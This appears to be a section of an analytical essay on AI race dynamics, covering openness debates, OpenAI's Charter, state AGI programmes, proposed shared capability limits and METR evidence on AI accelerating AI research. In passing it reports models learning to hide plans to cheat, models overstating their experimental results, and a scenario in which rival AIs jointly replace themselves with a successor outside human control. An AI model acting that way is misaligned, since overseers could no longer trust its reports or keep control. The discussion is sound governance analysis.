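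OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The announcement called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), a copy posted the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both have this wording. In OpenAI's own copy (2015), the sentence now ends "as possible". The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter form six days after the launch, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), so OpenAI probably changed it almost at once.

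Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI would then be helping Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He said that nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

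Alexander thought this made sense if AI improved slowly. There would then be many roughly equal AIs, and the main worry would be who controlled them. But if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human level in a month, nobody would control it long enough to benefit from having a copy. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes everything she learns but refrains from building the final system, Dr. Amoral downloads her work and builds it.

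Alexander also asked what the founders were afraid of. If a company slowly built up a monopoly in AI, the government could break it up or regulate it, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. A company could overpower the government only if its AI advanced too fast for anyone to react, and that is when publishing the research would be most dangerous. This is a good argument, but it assumes the government would act in time against a slow monopoly. A company that gradually gained control of the government through lobbying, as Kokotajlo later imagined, could keep it from acting.

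### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom gave the fullest reply to OpenAI's founders in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated the control problem, which is getting AI to do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is getting whoever controls it to act for the common good. He thought openness might help with the political problem but would make the control problem harder.

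If everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close together near the end of the race. If the last part of a safety method takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works, a project that is a year ahead can do the work and keep its lead, but one that is a month ahead has to skip it or let somebody less careful overtake. A long lead also helps if a safety method makes an AI a hundred times slower, because the project could use the slow version for a while and spend that time persuading or forcing others not to launch a faster, more dangerous one.

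Bostrom also expected a general move to openness to speed up safety research less than the AI research that creates the danger, because safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway. But he thought the effect on speed would be modest.

Openness does make it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits, which was Musk's argument for it. But Bostrom pointed out that it also affects who is likely to win. When projects keep their discoveries secret, each has to make all of them itself, so a project with twice as many researchers has more than twice the chance of winning. When projects share, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea, which even a tiny group has some chance of doing. Openness favours people who are already rich and powerful if computing power is the bottleneck, but it could put the future in the hands of someone working in a garage if the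 bottleneck is a single idea.

He was sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one. Developers who start from the same published code may build AIs with the same flaw. Competition among modern humans also did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them. He suggested that if several AIs were safer than one, a single developer might be better able to build several and keep them equally strong.

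Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and about a project's goals, and he wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to its safety work and supervise its plans. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about openness both within the AI safety community and outside it.

### A promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a distinction similar to Bostrom's. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much AI research it published, and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

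OpenAI also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

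In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a promise like the Charter's would reduce the danger in two ways, by removing a team from the race and by making a rival's success less unwelcome. It also eases the main difficulty of the single-project strategy, which was that the Singularity Institute needed its own careful team to win. Under the Charter, it is enough for some careful team to be ahead.

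The promise is much weaker in a crowded industry. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful, at the moment when it had the most to lose by admitting that one was. If four companies were within a few months of AGI, each could reasonably believe that its own chance of success was better than even, and it would be unclear who should assist whom. If two of them joined forces, the other two would still be racing.

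*Planning for AGI and beyond* restated OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project, and supported independent audits before the release of new systems. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the five principles for the company in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) do not include that promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going any further. Several projects would then wait together, whereas under the Charter the others would help one project finish. He still wanted as many people as possible to have AI, because he thought a handful of companies might otherwise control superintelligence.

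### Safety teams and outside evaluators

The Charter also gives a reason for doing safety work inside a leading company. OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company's own safety team can examine models before anyone else sees them, change how the company trains them, and argue against releasing them. Baker and colleagues found that a model could learn to hide its plans to cheat. To do so, they needed to read the model's private reasoning and alter its training, and few people outside OpenAI could have done either.

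The drawback of this approach is that an organisation that joins the leaders to make AI safer also adds a competitor. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, both went to work at OpenAI. In 2021 they helped found Anthropic, a rival that also argued that safety research needed access to the most advanced models.

A safety team also depends on its employer. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

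Outside evaluators can compare companies and publish conclusions that an employee would have to keep private. Paul Christiano's career shows how some of the work moved from companies to outside organizations. He led a team working on alignment at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a nonprofit whose evaluation group became METR, and joined the US government's new AI Safety Institute in 2024.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what an evaluator can and can't do. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers.

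That reason is hard to dismiss, since Bostrom had warned that sharing research would make the race closer. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and which of METR's findings depended on that material. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR thought much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. It also began to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But evaluators can work inside a company only if it invites them, and the company can carry on despite their conclusions. Only a government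 can compel every company in its territory, including those that would never invite an evaluator.

### MIRI turns to governments

By the time evaluators were working inside the companies, MIRI had stopped trying to help any project succeed. Its 2017 strategy had been to advise whichever careful project was in the lead, since MIRI was by then less likely to build the first advanced AI itself. It hoped this project could use a limited AI, like the task-directed one Taylor had described, to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, in which any reckless group might cause a catastrophe. The strategy still depended on one project being far enough ahead to use its AI before the others caught up.

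In January 2024 MIRI announced that its top priority was an international agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, so it did not think that helping the leading AI developer would prevent catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares put this case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought it no longer mattered how many projects there were or how careful the leading one was. They proposed a treaty under which an international authority would monitor advanced computer chips, perhaps in groups as small as eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would also ban research into more powerful AI methods, and would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

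In 2006, Yudkowsky had dismissed a worldwide agreement of this kind as unworkable. Building AI has since become far more expensive. He had imagined a seed AI that a small team could write, but the leading companies now train their systems in enormous data centres, on chips that very few factories can make. A few powerful countries could in principle police those chips and force everyone else to comply. Policing becomes harder as researchers find ways to build equally capable AI with fewer chips, so the proposed treaty would restrict research as well as hardware.

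### The single project returns as a state programme

MIRI wanted governments to stop the AI race, but other writers wanted one government to win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage large enough to disable even an opponent's nuclear weapons.

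Aschenbrenner's example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a two-year lead would be worth about as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He expected China to compete by building more power plants than the United States and stealing the algorithms of its AI companies, and he expected the US government to end up running the American effort.

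Aschenbrenner also thought a lead was necessary for safety, for much the same reason as Bostrom. He argued that developers might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they could trust their systems, and a country that was only two months ahead could not do so without losing its lead. He considered a safety treaty fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. The argument is much like the Singularity Institute's, but with a state in place of the small team and military powers as its rivals.

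Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) had already set out a more general version in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They wrote that if new technology makes a disastrous failure of cooperation more likely, one response is to improve international institutions. Another is to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. They did not say that the actor should be a government.

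In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, responded a month later. They accepted, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race would then be dangerous for three reasons:

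- **War.** China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The risk would be low only if China didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win. The first contradicts the assumptions, a project of that size could hardly stay secret, and the third means that the United States might lose.
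- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every other army would also endanger the country that built it. It gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and very quick growth is what makes a system hardest to control.
- **Concentrated power.** Even if the system obeyed its operators, it would give them so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

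They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race whatever the other does. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that the possible outcomes are worth this much to one of the countries:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
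| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is more than a half. If the dangers of winning the race reduce the 3 to a 2, holding back is better if *q* is more than a third. But if winning alone is worth 5, racing is worth 4*q* + 1, which is always more than 4*q*, so racing is better however much the country trusts its rival.

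Inspections can keep a trust dilemma from becoming a race by giving each side better reason to trust the other. Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would be clearly different from civilian AI. This is doubtful when the companies building the most advanced AI also sell it to the public, because inspectors might have to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one in the same building.

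The argument also works only on governments that believe in the dangers. A government that is confident it can control its superintelligence will value winning at more than 4 and see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Not everyone agreed that racing is destabilising, either. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how faster development could make the balance between states more stable.

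In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed leaving the work to one or more companies, with a government setting the rules and people in many countries owning shares. According to *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms*, this would be easier to arrange than a project led by the United Nations, because the companies and the US government would not have to give up as much power. Foreign investors would also have less reason to undermine a project they partly owned. Rich people would gain the most, since they have the most to invest, but Bostrom thought the result would still be less unequal than a project that represented only the United States.

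### Shared limits in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the companies had begun to propose limits on themselves. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning they should together slow work on the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reviewed the principles Amodei proposed for legislation, which included risk assessments, audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei merely asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

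On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This is a substantial change from the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI hoped that a careful project would finish the race. Altman and Brockman now thought that even a project that solved alignment should not go too far ahead of everyone else.

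The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is right if each company decides when its own safeguards are good enough, but not if somebody else does.

Altman and Brockman turned to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a way to measure AI models. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next.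 Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so a lower number means a better model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. This second stage of training teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems but doesn't count towards pretraining loss, so a company that had reached the limit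 could keep making its models more capable without breaking its promise.

Publishing such figures would help companies check that rivals were keeping to a limit. Without a limit, publishing them could do harm, because in the race model teams take more risks when they know how capable the others are.

Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Under Pachocki's proposal each company would make its own promise,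 which looks less like a pact between competitors. But the subscribers' case rests on public statements, so if a court accepts it, making the promises separately might not protect the companies.

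## Which picture fits AI development at the end of 2026?

Most of the evidence that can be checked so far fits the industry-wide picture, and several companies are currently close together in AI development. The shared limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026 matter most in that situation. The single-project picture depends on what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a stage that has barely begun.

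### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong searched the roughly 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, the reviewer asked whether the previous fifteen years would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's more.

| Question | Who did better, according to the reviewer | Qualification or objection |
|---|---|---|
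| Will Cyc's hand-entered knowledge lead to powerful AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Cyc still has customers |
| Will programmers build AI before anyone emulates a brain? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| Can different systems share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Companies mostly train each new model from scratch |
| Do improvements to one system help the others? | Hanson, who said yes | Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI's changes to its own mind |
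| Does AI need vast computing power? | Hanson, who said it mattered more than new designs | Better algorithms might have managed with much less |

The reviewer found it harder to judge whether AI needs the knowledge people have built up over centuries. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence for his view. But language models, which are far more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

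Overall, the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead. One commenter reread the debate and thought that Yudkowsky's mistakes, such as dismissing large neural networks, could be fixed, while Hanson's position was hard to defend at all. Another recalled that Hanson had expected each skill to need its own engineering, so a single network that writes both essays and software should have surprised him. A third suspected that a prediction was too vague to score if people still argue about how it turned out.

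The main disagreement was over the chance that one AI would suddenly pull away from the rest. No AI has done so, but on both men's views the absence of such a jump was the most likely outcome by now, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

### How close are the leaders?

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026 and an OpenAI model second. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them.

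The lead has also passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, so being ahead in 2024 did not let OpenAI shut out its competitors. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tracked each company separately on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast as before in mid-to-late 2024, and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI.

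METR's time horizons can express such gaps as a ratio. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

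Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, the lead formula gives a six-month lead a value of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the leader's model can handle tasks that take a person 27 hours, the model of a rival six months behind can handle tasks that take about eight and a half. With a three-month lead, the leader's model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the rival's can.

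The doubling time is the more reliable half of this calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, so a six-month lead still multiplies the time horizon by between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this error would affect every model on the same tasks and largely cancel out of the ratio.

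The ratio's meaning is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with 3.2 times the time horizon isn't 3.2 times as useful, and certainly doesn't give its owner 3.2 times as much power.

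Public rankings can also hide a gap, because companies use models internally before they release them. Suppose one company releases each model immediately and another waits six months. If their public models are equally capable, the second company is six months ahead. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks outsiders can see the recent acceleration only when they count unreleased models. He adds that companies run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Nobody outside the companies can compare their best internal models directly.

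### Insight, computing power and data

In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. If so, a small team with the right idea could have overtaken everybody. But the present boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest experiments doubled about every six months, a pace no basement project could have matched.

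One commenter on the 2023 review suggested that if today's chips were sent back to 2008, researchers might gradually work out how to use them. If they received today's papers instead, they might get a long way with the machines they already had. Yudkowsky's similar defence is that recent results needed so much computing power because human researchers weren't clever enough to do without it. The last decade can't refute this, and it would matter a great deal if AIs doing research turned out to be clever enough.

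Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the sources of efficiency gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. This seems to support Hanson's view that what an AI knows matters more than its architecture, though some of the gain from data also came from insight, since the newer collections were better partly because researchers had found cleverer ways to filter and extract text.

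Their experiments were also tiny compared with commercial ones, and some ideas help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If many real designs behave like this, Patel and Han's figure for model design is too low. A rival with the same ideas but fewer chips would also gain less from them, which would help the richest companies stay ahead.

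### Do methods still spread?

Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that improvements would not transfer easily between them. Designs did differ in 2008, but most of the field has since settled on one, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help systems that translate, recognise speech or write code. The 2023 review concluded without much hesitation that Hanson was right on this point.

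Sharing what a model has learned is harder. The reviewer's best example was image generators that people merge by averaging their weights, but commenters pointed out that this works only if the models started from the same weights and were trained similarly for a while. Hobbyists had also trained open models on GPT-4's answers, a cruder method that passes on some of a model's abilities to people who have never seen its code.

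Methods may also spread between rivals with a long delay. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 coincided with its first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's acceleration a year later came from the same advance. The data are sparse, and Anthropic may have sped up for other reasons. If nostalgebraist is right, the method spread as Hanson expected, but the year's delay was significant, because time horizon grows about tenfold in a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

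Companies act as if their secrets are valuable, as Anthropic did when it censored METR's October assessment. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he wrote that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Once a method is published, AI may help it spread faster, because developers train new models on recent papers, which can describe a rival's ideas.

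### How much does AI speed up AI research?

For its October assessment, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

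On those figures, a company now working at twice its old pace would drop to 1.2 times the old pace if it lost its AI. AI would therefore account for about 40 per cent of its current progress, a little short of Bostrom's crossover.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. The argument has three steps:

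1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to speed up by more than a factor of two. For example, if they supplied 60 per cent of the old pace, they have to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labour. Finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
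3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required amount keeps growing. Cotra's estimate for the present is about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which is consistent with a factor of ten. But that is a lot to expect from tools that mainly write code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doing it instantly only doubles the researcher's speed. To reach a factor of ten, AI must also save most of the time researchers spend choosing what to try and interpreting the results.

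Some evidence suggests that AI is still weak at that kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

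These failures don't rule out a large speed-up. If Hanson was right that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, a company can go much faster by automating those while people still supply the great ideas. The company can check the small improvements by running them. Epoch AI has found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models. If so, companies across the field made the same jump at different times, and coding agents contributed less than METR thought. The material that Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so outsiders can't settle the question. METR thought that non-AI causes played a larger part in late 2025 than they did a year later.

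OpenAI's loss figures look like a second sign of acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had scored on the same unseen sample of its own code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

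But people may have produced this jump without much help from AI. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) recalled that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman had described its spring 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problem, then applied the research it had saved up and used computing power that was already available. This is plausible, and it would mean that a company's progress can stay hidden for a long time and then show up within months.

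Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Progress on broader measures did not speed up along with OpenAI's progress on loss. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which loss does not measure.

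### Will the companies stay close together?

People have done most AI research so far, and their knowledge spreads between companies when they publish papers and change employers. Companies have also released their strong models within months of making them, so everyone's tools have improved at about the same time. Both practices help followers keep up, but both could weaken. If AI systems do more of the research, less knowledge may spread through hiring, and a company that uses its best model for its own research may decide that selling access isn't worth the help it gives competitors.

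Past growth is weak evidence about feedback that had not yet started. If two companies grow exponentially at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant whether or not a feedback loop is about to separate them.

Delays also set followers back further when progress is fast. Suppose that a company halves the doubling time of its models' time horizon from 3.6 months to 1.8, and that its rivals take a year to do the same, as Anthropic may have done with reasoning models. During that year, the ratio of the company's time horizon to its rivals' grows by a factor of 10. If the rivals need only two months, the factor is about 1.5.

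Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on software explosions, went through the feedback loop stage by stage in *Updates from METR report* (2026):

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in useful work.
- **From more labour to more research.** Here Davidson changed his mind only slightly. Anthropic has doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but the shortage may come later.
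- **From more research to better AI.** This also looks somewhat stronger than before, because reinforcement learning has produced a lot of progress for the effort.

Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner and considers an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, but he still calls one "far from inevitable". His argument is about how fast AI improves, and each stage would work the same way if it happened in several companies at once.

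### Several self-improving companies

The most likely development from here may be that several companies each use their own AI to build its successor in private, while still hiring from one another, buying similar chips and learning from one another's products. This would fit neither of the original pictures. Yudkowsky's feedback loop would be running, but in several organisations at once, each with thousands of employees and enormous data centres.

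Whether this ends with one winner depends partly on what limits research once AI labour is plentiful. If the limit is computing power, a company can't get far ahead merely by having better AI researchers. It also needs the money to buy more chips than its rivals. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 10-fold and 3.5-fold a year, they would have 74 and 26 per cent of their combined revenue after one year, and 89 and 11 per cent after two. Such rates rarely last, and cheap open-weight models hold down the prices that either company can charge. But a company could come to dominate this way without any secret breakthrough.

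If progress is limited by ideas, whether the leader stays ahead depends on how fast rivals can copy it by hiring its staff, stealing its models or using their own AIs to work out what it has done. AI labour speeds up this reverse engineering as well as original research, and nobody knows which it speeds up more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues imagined the mixed case in detail in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A fictional American company stays a few months ahead of its domestic rivals by using each AI to build the next. Chinese spies steal one of its models, which keeps a Chinese project in the race. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor that people do not control. The competition lasts almost to the end but still produces a single winner, much as Wei Dai had feared.

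Cotra thinks that METR's findings, taken at face value, point to much faster progress than the *AI 2027* team expected. A simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. She doesn't conclude that only one company would have it.

The strongest case against expecting a single winner is still Hanson's and Christiano's argument that selling improvements pays for more of them. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold access to models they could have kept to themselves. A widening gap between the models companies sell and the ones they use themselves would be a sign that this is changing, but outsiders would have trouble seeing it.
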